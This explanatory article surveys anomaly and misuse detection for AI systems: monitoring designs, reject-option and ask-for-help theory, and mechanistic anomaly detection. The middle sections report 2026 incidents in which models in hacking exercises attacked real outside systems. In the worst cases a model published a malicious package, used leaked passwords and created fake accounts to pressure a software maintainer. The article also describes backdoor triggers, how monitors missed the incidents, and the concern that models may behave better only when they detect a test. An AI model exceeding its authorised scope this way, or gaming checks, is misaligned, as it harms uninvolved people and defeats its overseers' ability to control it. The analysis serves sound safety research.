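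This suits a bank worried about dishonest employees or stolen passwords, because the bank can look up the original conversations and knows what its staff should be doing. Detecting stolen passwords is among the best uses of anomaly detection in this field, because the monitor can compare an account with its own past. If an account that has only been used to summarise contracts is suddenly used to probe networks at night, the change suggests a stolen password even if other staff at the bank routinely probe networks.

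The arrangement works less well if the customer is the attacker, because the attacker then receives the alarm. It also makes attacks across several customers harder to see. Someone with stolen passwords from two banks would leave half the evidence in each bank's storage, and connecting it would presumably require some information to leave both banks' storage. Anthropic also loses a source of feedback, because its staff can't read flagged conversations to learn which alarms were false, and it does not train classifiers on this data.

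Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes an OpenAI system that looks for misuse across related interactions and sends the company a narrowly defined safety signal instead of the text. A signal that contains more information is more useful to investigators but less private.

### Google's anomaly detector for agents

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection relies on novelty more directly. It monitors AI agents that businesses build on Google's platform, and has been available to selected customers since September 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, explains that a quick first pass scans all traffic for statistical anomalies. A language model then examines the unusual sessions in depth, and the system reports each finding with a severity level and an explanation.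 It looks for misused tools and privileges, instructions that an outsider has planted in material the agent reads, and malfunctions such as endless loops.

In one example, a user asks an agent to list a company's stock 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the same tool until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call fails or clearly breaks a rule. The user could be a competitor copying the catalogue or an employee doing the annual stocktake. The first pass can only establish that the session is unusual, and the language model needs information about who is asking, and why, to tell the two apart.

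There appears to be no published recall or false alarm rate for the system, so the evidence for it so far is a plausible design and some examples. The second stage can't catch what the first misses, so the activity of an attacker who copied 100 items a day might never reach the language model. Google is developing a way for customers to write their own detectors and test them on past traffic. This would let them measure false alarms, but they could measure recall only for known incidents.

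### How new misuse looks

Hendrycks and colleagues argued in 2021 that malicious users have to keep trying new strategies because familiar ones get blocked. Anthropic's threat reports describe cases that seem to support this. In one operation against about 50 organisations, an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords between sessions. However, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that its cases are the most notable and novel ones rather than typical misuse, so they can't show how common new strategies are.

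Much misuse looks like legitimate work. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) note that the same tool can protect a network or break into one, and that most people who ask an AI model for security help are defenders. A novelty detector trained on ordinary traffic would therefore treat security requests as normal, including those from attackers. If those requests were left out of its training data, the detector would flag them, but most of the people it flagged would be defenders.

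Ifeng reports that an administrator can note in the self-assessment instruction that a team has permission to look for flaws in a particular system. Claude then does not flag work on that system but still flags attacks on others. The note gives Claude context that the conversation lacks, much as knowing about a contract let the supercomputing centre dismiss alerts about the testers it had hired.

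Biology is harder, because a mistake could kill many more people. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. When the company launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology queries rather than rely on detecting these actors. This also turned away many legitimate researchers.

A review of old conversations shows how hard it is to tell misuse from testing afterwards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how an internal setting had switched off the bioweapon filters and the logging of flagged chats. Anthropic later had a model search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful answers to test a model. Staff read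 the other 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

This is more reassuring about the 62 than about the rest. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its contractors, and a red-teaming role would have given them a good excuse for harmful requests. If five of the 378 red-teaming conversations had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two times in three. A novelty score would have been a poor way to choose which conversations to read, because asking for help with a dangerous pathogen was part of the job.

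## Agents that ask for help in unfamiliar situations

An alarm is useful only if the response to it does less damage than carrying on would have. A system can refuse to act or ask someone more competent, and both have drawbacks.

### The cost of refusing

The classic rule for a classifier that is allowed to refuse, an arrangement known as the reject option, comes from a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and a refusal costs $c$. If the classifier gives its most probable label, its expected cost is the probability that this label is wrong. It should therefore refuse when

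$$\max_y p(y \mid x) \leq 1 - c,$$

which is how *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule for any number of classes.

Suppose a wrong diagnosis costs £1,000 and referring the patient to a specialist costs £200, so $c$ is 0.2. If the classifier is 75% confident, answering has an expected cost of £250, so it should refer the patient. At 90% confidence, the expected cost is £100, so it should answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the classifier only has to determine whether the probability is above or below 80%, not estimate it exactly.

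However, as *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes, the rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which they never are in practice. A network that is wrongly 99% confident in its diagnosis of a disease it has never seen would put the expected cost of answering at £10, and answer. The problem gets worse as errors become more expensive. If an error would cost £10 million, the classifier should answer only above 99.998% confidence, and nobody can trust a network's confidence to that precision on unfamiliar inputs. This is why it helps to add a novelty detector, which can trigger a refusal even when confidence is high.

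Chow's rule also treats the cost of refusing as fixed, although that cost depends on who takes over. Learning to defer corrects this by training a system to compare itself with a particular expert. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that such a system should defer when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking. If the classifier is 70% likely to be right, its expected loss is £300. A specialist who is 95% likely to be right costs £50 in expected errors plus £200 for the referral, or £250 in total, so the classifier should defer. If the disease is so rare that the specialist is only 75% likely to be right, deferring costs £450, so the classifier should answer even though it is just as unsure as before.

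### Learning when some mistakes are permanent

An agent that acts many times can also learn from the answers it gets. Most learning theory assumes that the agent can try everything and recover from its mistakes, but this assumption fails if one mistake ends the attempt. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that faces a situation $x_t$ in each of $T$ rounds. The agent either takes an action $y_t$ or queries a mentor, who shows it what they would do.

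Let $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round $t$, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product of these chances. Its regret is the gap between the mentor's product and its own:

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t, y_t),$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. The product makes this a demanding goal. An agent with a 0.1% risk in each round has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds. The total added risk therefore has to approach zero as $T$ grows, and the share of rounds with a query should approach zero too. The agent never observes $\mu_t$, because the world reveals only whether a catastrophe happened.

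To learn anything about situations in which it hasn't asked, the agent needs knowledge to carry over between similar ones. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalisation:

$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \leq L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

In words, an action the mentor chose in situation $x'$ is almost as safe in a similar situation $x$ as the mentor's choice for $x$. The constant $L$ limits how quickly the difference in safety can grow as the situations become less similar.

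Even with this assumption, the general result is negative. If the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help approaches zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that it almost certainly causes a catastrophe the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so the agent learns nothing about the other sections from a query in one. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and the agent makes 1,000 queries. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and with two possible actions about half of its guesses are wrong. With $L = 1$, each wrong guess has on average a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is roughly 1 in 77,000.

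### Why asking can work

The positive result also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Formally, the class must have finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension if the situations aren't too concentrated on a few points. Roughly, both dimensions count how many situations can be independent, meaning that the mentor's choices in some give no information about the choices in the rest. The example with thousands of unrelated sections violates this condition because the number of sections grows without limit as $T$ does.

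The algorithm combines ordinary learning with a novelty detector:

1. In a random sample of rounds, ask the mentor and reduce the weight of every candidate policy that would have acted differently.
2. In the other rounds, draw a policy according to the weights and see which action it proposes.
3. Find the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose that action. If it is too far away, ask the mentor. Otherwise, take the action.

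The first two steps keep the number of mistakes small. The third limits the harm from each mistake, because the agent acts alone only when the mentor has approved the same action in a similar situation. Over a longer horizon the agent makes more mistakes in total, but it also uses a stricter distance threshold, and the harm per mistake falls faster than the number of mistakes rises. Queries become rarer because the agent eventually has an earlier answer from a situation close to almost every new one.

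If a single number describes each situation, the bounds for a million rounds allow about 100 mistakes that each add a risk of 0.0001, ignoring constants and logarithms. The total added risk is then 1%, and the agent asks for help in 10% of rounds. Over a billion rounds, the total added risk falls to 0.1%, and the agent asks in about 3% of rounds.

These figures get much worse when a situation takes more numbers to describe, because covering the space takes far more queries. With ten numbers and a million rounds, the same formulas give an added risk of 52% and queries in 72% of rounds. A camera image has thousands of numbers. The theorem is therefore best read as a proof that safe learning is possible in principle, and its guarantee means little for any realistic agent.

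Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents that also have to earn rewards. In their example, one action leads to Heaven forever and the other to Hell forever, and the agent can't tell which is which without asking. Under some earlier theories, an agent in Hell counted as successful because no other action there would have been better. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who went to Heaven. Their agent starts with no data, and they expect an initial dataset would greatly reduce the number of queries. They concede that the algorithm needs to measure distances perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect OOD detector.

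The distances must also reflect differences that affect whether an action is safe. If a medical agent's records omit allergies, two patients can look identical even though a drug that is safe for one would kill the other. Local generalisation then fails, and the agent has no reason to ask for help because the second patient looks familiar.

### The coin that the agent did not represent

Experiments with CoinRun, a simple video game, show this problem in practice. The player starts at the left and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the trained agent often ran past it to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

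In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let such an agent ask for help on 1,000 levels with moved coins. The mentor was a second agent trained on such levels. Five of the detectors used the agent's uncertainty about its next action, measured for example by the highest probability it gave to any action or by the entropy of those probabilities. Two used Deep SVDD, one applied to the raw image and the other to the agent's activations. Deep SVDD is a network that learns to map familiar inputs close to one central point and scores new inputs by their distance from it.

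Trinh and colleagues varied the thresholds to cover the whole range of query rates. For instance, when they set a threshold that the agent would cross in 20% of training steps, it asked for help in about 20% of steps on the new levels. With every detector, the agent got the coin more often than it did alone, even when it asked very rarely. The five uncertainty scores did about equally well, Deep SVDD on raw images did barely better, and Deep SVDD on activations did best.

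But asking for help at random moments worked clearly better than using uncertainty scores to decide when to ask, and about as well as using Deep SVDD. The agent that used uncertainty scores mostly asked when it reached the right-hand wall, after it had already missed the coin. Random requests were spread over the whole level, so some came early enough to help. The gain over acting alone therefore came from having a good mentor, and is not evidence that the detectors detected the danger.

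To find out what better timing could achieve, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the new levels to decide when to ask. Both did far better than any detector, and better than the mentor alone. The controller that received the raw image asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was absent. The one that received only the agent's activations asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1% of steps, compared with 13.4% when it was absent) and relied on asking near ledges instead. The activations apparently contained no information about the coin, since the agent could succeed in training by running to the right.

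More varied training can remove this failure without any detector. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find them throughout the level. But this only works if someone thinks to vary the coin's position during training.

Asking at random also works well outside CoinRun. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random was among the stronger ones. Simple confidence scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in ten environments. Controllers trained on the test conditions also did substantially better in ten environments than the methods without that advantage, so most of the possible improvement would come from better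 decisions about when to ask.

### Language model agents that ask or quit

Language models give somewhat better results. In *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026), a small model passes a step to a larger one when the perplexity of its proposed action is high. On simulated household tasks, one small model succeeded 68% of the time alone and 81% of the time when it deferred about 15% of steps to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 alone reached 78%, and deferring random steps reached 77%. Most of the gain again came from the helper. Chance could explain the 4-point lead over random deferral for this pair of models, but the same pattern appeared in other pairs. In failing attempts, uncertainty tended to rise only when the small model was already well into a bad plan.

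An agent can also stop working on the task. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 144 tasks with simulated tools and ambiguous instructions, such as to give a delivery person access to a home when it was unclear whom the user meant. Telling the models that they could quit raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling them that they must quit if they couldn't rule out harm raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

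Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks with almost no loss of helpfulness, but it had scored only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness to begin with, and the loss seems too small to be typical. The simulator was designed to make agents fail, so the test can't show how often the same instruction would make them abandon ordinary work.

Asking a useful question is harder for an agent than quitting. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) withheld three to five necessary facts from each of 300 programming and database tasks, and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated human. With all the facts, four leading models of early 2026 solved 75% to 89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to work out what to ask, they solved 4% to 24%. Missing one fact was enough to fail a task. An agent with an independent 60% chance of noticing each of four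 gaps would find all four only 13% of the time.

Many of the gaps appeared only once work had begun. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of them when it could explore the database, but 11% when it saw only the instructions. An agent that asked all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of the gaps. Training a 32-billion-parameter model with rewards for relevant questions improved both its questions and its success rate, and the gains carried over between programming and database tasks.

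Newer models still ask few questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users who leave some requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked for clarification in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model exceeded 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked, only 24% were about something the user had left out, and more than half were about things the user had already said.

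### When deferring fails

The safety of these methods depends on the mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell guarantee only that the agent will be about as safe as its mentor, and they suggest avoiding applications for which no reliably safe mentor exists. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a theoretical agent that hands control to a mentor at the first sign of a specified catastrophic event, but its guarantee requires that no mentor ever causes such an event, even after taking over a situation that others created. Ordinary mentors make mistakes. In *PersonaCUABench*, 9% of the simulated user's answers contradicted the task, and runs with such an answer scored 0.14, versus 0.29 for other runs. An unprecedented hazard may also be as unfamiliar to the mentor as it is to the agent.

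The mentor also needs time to answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several agents that share one person's attention, so each question delays the others. An agent can ask early, keep searching while it waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. This saves the person's attention when the answer is available elsewhere, but an emergency may affect every agent at once.

A late handover can also leave a person with a problem that is harder to fix. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service. When a question exceeded the AI system's abilities and an algorithm passed the chat to a person, service was about as good as in chats that people handled from the start, though the chats took 19.1% longer. Service was worse in chats that the algorithm escalated because of the customer's emotions. Staff who stepped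 in on their own initiative, before the algorithm did, could partly reverse the deterioration.

If nobody answers, the agent needs a safe default. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) lets a question include a default answer that applies after a time limit. In its example, a customer with two orders asks to cancel one without saying which. Cancelling neither is a sensible default, unless one is about to ship. Some situations have no safe default. For example, an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave both the old and the new database unusable. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) notes that an early irreversible action limits which corrections remain possible. The best time to ask is therefore before the first such action, although the agent may then have little evidence that anything is wrong.

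Finally, an agent may recognise that it should ask and go ahead anyway. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) compared ten models' judgements of proposed actions with their behaviour when given the same tasks and simulated tools. Every model chose to ask less often when acting than when judging, and for one the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Part of the drop may be harmless, because the acting models didn't see the proposed action and could choose a safer one, such as moving a file to the trash instead of deleting it permanently.

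When an action was permanent, the models were less likely to judge that they should go ahead, by 17 to 63 percentage points depending on the model. In a separate test, three of the models were given explicit written rules and made the right decision at least 97% of the time. A company can therefore get more reliable behaviour by listing the actions that always need permission, and its software can block those actions until a person approves them. The block works even if the agent doesn't notice anything unusual, but it covers only the actions that someone thought to list.

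## Failures on inputs that look ordinary

An agent that asks for help only in unfamiliar situations will not ask when a dangerous situation looks familiar. A detector that reads only a model's input can respond only to differences in that input, so it gives no protection when the model fails on inputs that resemble the model's training data. It also misses dangers that depend on facts the input doesn't reveal, for example when a computer that the prompt describes as a practice machine actually belongs to a company.

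Suppose a detector raises an alarm for some set $A$ of inputs. Let $P(A)$ be the share of harmless cases that fall in this set, which is the false alarm rate, and $Q(A)$ the share of dangerous ones, which is the recall. Then

$$Q(A)-P(A) \;\leq\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |Q(x)-P(x)|.$$

The right-hand side, called the total variation distance, measures how much the inputs differ between dangerous and harmless cases. If both kinds of case produce the same inputs equally often, the distance is 0 and recall can't exceed the false alarm rate. Suppose 5% of dangerous cases contain a phrase that never occurs in harmless ones, and the other 95% have inputs just like harmless ones. The distance is then 0.05, so any detector with a 1% false alarm rate can catch at most 6% of the dangerous cases.

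Many dangerous inputs look ordinary but differ from harmless ones in some detail that affects the model but not the detector. A better detector could help with these, so this section distinguishes three ways a model can fail on ordinary-looking input.

Models make mistakes even on familiar inputs, so a perfect novelty detector leaves a classifier's tested error rate unchanged. If the mistakes are unrelated to how unusual an input looks, an alarm that flags 1% of ordinary inputs catches about 1% of the mistakes. The detectors in the MOOD benchmark did little better than that on false reports about tools.

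Hidden triggers are input details that somebody has trained a model to react to. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 proposal by Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a model that performs normally on clean data but gives an extreme output on "backdoor" inputs. An input detector may well notice a trigger that is a string of random characters, but it probably won't notice one that is a common first name. ARC expects that recognising a trigger when it appears is much easier than finding it beforehand by inspecting the model, and theoretical results in cryptography imply that some planted triggers can't be found by any practical inspection.

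The most worrying failure involves a capable model that behaves well until it judges that the stakes are real. In ARC's example, a network is trained to predict videos but chooses whatever outputs it expects to lead to the most paperclips. During training it predicts accurately because it concludes that it must do so to survive. After deployment it gives deliberately wrong answers to help a robot rebellion. The videos may be as ordinary as before, but the network has reached a different conclusion about its own situation, perhaps from a clue as small as a date.

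### Practice exercises connected to real systems

Several incidents in 2026 show how a familiar prompt can lead to real harm. They happened during capture-the-flag exercises, a common test of hacking skill in which a model has to retrieve hidden information from a practice network. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, covers four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during such exercises. All four prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts listed the systems the model was allowed to attack.

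The models went wrong in different ways:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a company's database.
- An internal research model lost its practice target when the target shut down automatically. It searched for the target, concluded that it was inside a replica of the internet and broke into an unrelated system. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.
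- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one in the exercise. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it had permission to attack.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to stop eight times. The stop command didn't work, and the model eventually broke into somebody else's machine.

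The Opus 4.7 case is the closest to a simple mistake. In the Opus 4.6 case, the agent noticed that something was wrong and tried to hand the task back, but nothing was in place to receive it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026 during an exercise it had deliberately connected to the internet. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to Mythos 5, which had 43 runs. In the most severe one, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world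 harm.

| Possible signal | Anthropic's incidents | AISI's incident |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Routine exercise | Routine exercise |
| Surroundings | A live internet connection that should not have existed | A live internet connection that AISI had allowed |
| Actions | In the worst case, a search for phone numbers and cryptocurrency | Fake accounts and unusual data transfers |

The prompts would probably have looked ordinary to a novelty detector, since the exercises were routine. The AISI runs make this inference fairly safe. All 122 runs used the same challenge, presumably with much the same instructions, so a detector that read only the instructions would have given nearly the same score to the ten runs that went wrong as to the 112 that didn't.

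The tool outputs Mythos 5 received contained much more evidence that it was acting on real systems than its reasoning acknowledged. Anthropic showed these outputs one at a time to fresh copies of the model, which judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly described the incoming evidence as real after only 1% of its actions. Its written reasoning treated the output as part of a simulation in 72% of cases and did not address whether it was real in 27%.

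Part of the problem may be that current data looks unusual to a model trained on older data. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's full technical study, lists the bad arguments that models gave for treating the maintainer as simulated. One was that timestamps on the web showed 2026, which was the correct year. A far more common one was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such files. A model's sense of what is unusual was therefore a poor guide to whether the target was real.

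An anomaly alarm on network traffic stopped the AISI incident, but only after agents had been acting against real people for some time. Security staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's research systems and contained the incident about an hour after discovering it.

Anthropic found its incidents only by searching old records. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed some transcripts with internet access. The company didn't find the fourth, a January incident with Opus 4.6, until August. It then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The incidents comprised seven runs, so if each run had one transcript, about one in 1.3 million of the flagged transcripts belonged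 to an incident. Anthropic could use such a crude filter because it already knew which sign to look for.

### When the models learned that the target was real

To find out what caused the behaviour, both organisations edited the information the models could see and restarted them from saved points in the transcripts. Another AI model simulated the replies of outside systems, so the replays could not harm anyone.

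Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 stronger hints that it was on the real internet, such as genuine-looking security certificates. Just before committing to upload the package, it wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of replays without these hints and 88% with them. But it acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time either way. It stopped pursuing its original route only when a tool returned an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

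The other models responded to different information. When Anthropic inserted a sentence saying the environment was real into the research model's reasoning, the model backed off in every replay, compared with 5.5% without the sentence. Evidence that the company was real made no difference to Opus 4.7, which had already identified it as real. A notice that access was not permitted cut Opus 4.7's rate of acting against the company from 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read data. An explicit operator instruction cut the rate to zero.

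AISI got a more troubling result with Mythos 5. In long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to that summary, which stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack was out of bounds and would do harm. But with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 replays, counting preparation for an attack as continuing it. When the summary also told it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25.

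Where the information appeared may explain some of the difference between the two studies. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder was the latest message, but in only 40% if three of the model's turns came after it. AISI's clarifications were in a summary at the start of replays that could last 50 turns, so the model's later activity may have outweighed them. This is an inference, because neither study ran the other's test.

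These results are evidence against relying on an alarm that only warns the agent. The message "this situation is unusual" is much weaker than the evidence Mythos 5 disregarded. Six of the seven models AISI compared also frequently continued the attack in conditions where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. An alarm therefore has to block the action or alert someone outside the model.

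The incidents do not show a model waiting for real stakes before it misbehaves. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight, and Mythos 5 mostly wrote that the targets were fake. In later tests across 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 5 in 1% and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect that they were in a test of alignment than Mythos 5, which considered this in only 2% of runs. The researchers say they can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising when someone is checking their behaviour.

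In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated. They were, so its behaviour there is weak evidence of how it would act on a real network.

### Which monitors would have caught the incidents

Anthropic also ran several existing monitors, none of them novelty detectors, on the transcripts of the first three incidents. The offline monitor is a language model that reviews transcripts afterwards for sabotage and recklessness. Auto mode is a feature of Claude Code that checks each action before the agent takes it. The cyber classifiers look for hacking of any kind.

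| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline monitor | Flags about 1% of actions | Flags the incident, probably only because the model wrote about the harm | Flags about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Auto mode | Blocks 66% of actions | Blocks 7% | Blocks 55% |
| Cyber classifiers | Flag over 40% of turns | Flag over 40% of turns | Flag over 40% of turns |

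The offline monitor missed the worst incident because it relied on a claim in the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic showed it only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. But for the research model, removing the reasoning made the monitor stop flagging anything. A monitor that reads each transcript both with and without the reasoning might catch both incidents, but with more false alarms.

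The cyber classifiers would have been useless as alarms here, despite their good results in the table. They detect hacking, and the exercises consisted entirely of hacking. They fire within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions describe an attack, so they would also stop every legitimate exercise.

In Anthropic's cases, a much simpler check would have been enough. The exercises were not supposed to have internet access, so a monitor could have flagged any connection to a public address, whatever the model wrote. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, and it now uses monitors that halt a run when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet. Such a rule requires someone to define exactly what is normal, and it would have raised no alarm in AISI's test, where a connection was normal.

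A reliable way to quit can also help. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an extra instruction that let it end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every replay, the model quit within four turns of losing its target. Quitting then would have prevented the incident without the model having to judge whether the internet was real.

### Looking for an abnormal reason

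Mechanistic anomaly detection is the main reply to the objection that models can fail on inputs that look ordinary. It involves looking for anomalies in how a model reaches its output. ARC explains it with the example of a network that predicts what the cameras in a diamond vault will show. The network usually predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. On a new input, it might predict the same picture for a different reason, which is that a thief will have replaced the diamond with a fake.

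ARC starts from trusted cases in which the diamond really does stay put. A "normal reason" is an explanation of how the network's weights produce the predicted picture across those cases. For a new input $x^*$, the detector then asks how much of the deviation

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

the normal reason accounts for. Here $f$ is a number that describes the output, such as how strongly the network predicts a safe-looking diamond, and $\mathbb{E}[f]$ is its average over the trusted cases.

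Suppose $f$ is the sum of two parts, one that tracks the diamond and one that tracks tampering with the cameras. In the trusted cases nobody touches the cameras, so all the variation in $f$ comes from the first part. The average of $f$ over these cases is 5, and a new input gives 9. If the first part accounts for the whole increase of 4, $f$ has risen for the normal reason. If the first part has fallen by 2 and the second has risen by 6, the output is still 9, but the detector should raise an alarm.

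This separates the method from the novelty detectors in earlier sections. A network can process a strange input in a normal way, which needs no alarm, or an ordinary input in a strange way. If the method works, it might catch the video predictor when it starts giving dishonest answers. The network uses its knowledge of the world for both honest and dishonest answers, but ARC hopes that different mechanisms produce them. The operators could then shut the system down and retrain it on the flagged case. ARC concedes that this may not be enough if a shutdown would be catastrophic, or if nobody can work out the right answer even after the alarm.

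Detectors that read a network's internal activations have the same mathematical limit as input detectors, because activations are computed from the input and identical inputs produce identical activations. Reading activations can still help when a dangerous input merely looks ordinary, or when evidence about the world reaches the model during a task, as it did in the cybersecurity incidents. It can't reveal a fact about the world if nothing the model has read contains evidence of that fact.

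The larger difficulty is defining what a reason is. In 2022, ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation and thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for large networks would be impossible. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a practical side of this problem, which is that current tools can identify which features are active in a network but do not isolate the mechanisms in its parameters that connect those features.

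*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tries to avoid the need for an explanation by using influence functions, which estimate how far two examples depend on the same parameters. Leaving aside the sign, the standard formula is

$$I(x,x') = \nabla L(x)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x').$$

The gradient $\nabla L(x)$ measures how the model's loss on example $x$ changes with each parameter, and $H$ corrects for how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Suppose a model has two parameters and $H$ is the identity matrix. If a trusted example has the gradient (3, 0) and a new one has (2, 0), their influence is 6, so they rely on the same parameter. If the new gradient is (0, 2), the influence is 0. If a new example has near-zero influence with every trusted example, its output probably comes from a different mechanism, and the detector can flag it even if no one knows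 what that mechanism does.

All these methods need trusted examples in which the model does the right thing for the right reason. The Mythos 5 incident suggests how hard it can be to find such examples. Anthropic found milder forms of biased reasoning in roughly 2% to 3% of the model's training episodes. In about 0.025%, the model justified a reckless or dishonest act by saying that its surroundings were simulated, which was true because much of training takes place in simulations. If the trusted examples came from training, "this is only a simulation" would be among the normal reasons, and a mechanistic detector might have found nothing abnormal in the incident. Nobody appears to have tested this, but by definition the method can't detect a bad habit that the trusted examples share.

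### Tests on models with two ways of answering

Researchers have tested anomaly detection on small models trained to switch between two ways of answering. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), a model answers correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and uses a faulty rule when the name is Bob. The detector is trained only on easy questions with Alice's name, then has to distinguish hard questions with Bob's name from hard questions with Alice's.

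Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, noticed that a detector could succeed by recognising the name alone, so they built a harder version. It has 16 names that call for correct answers and 16 that call for the faulty rule. The detector's trusted examples use four of the names that call for correct answers, and the test uses only names the detector has never seen. This made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every dataset but one, so the earlier detectors had probably relied partly on the names.

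The best detector, which used activations and unlabelled test examples, reached an average AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B and 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. If the scores of normal and abnormal cases follow normal distributions with equal spread, it would catch about 43% of abnormal cases on Mistral and 12% on Llama while wrongly flagging 1% of normal cases. Detectors that had only the trusted examples did somewhat worse, and they are the ones that matter for catching a dangerous failure the first time it happens.

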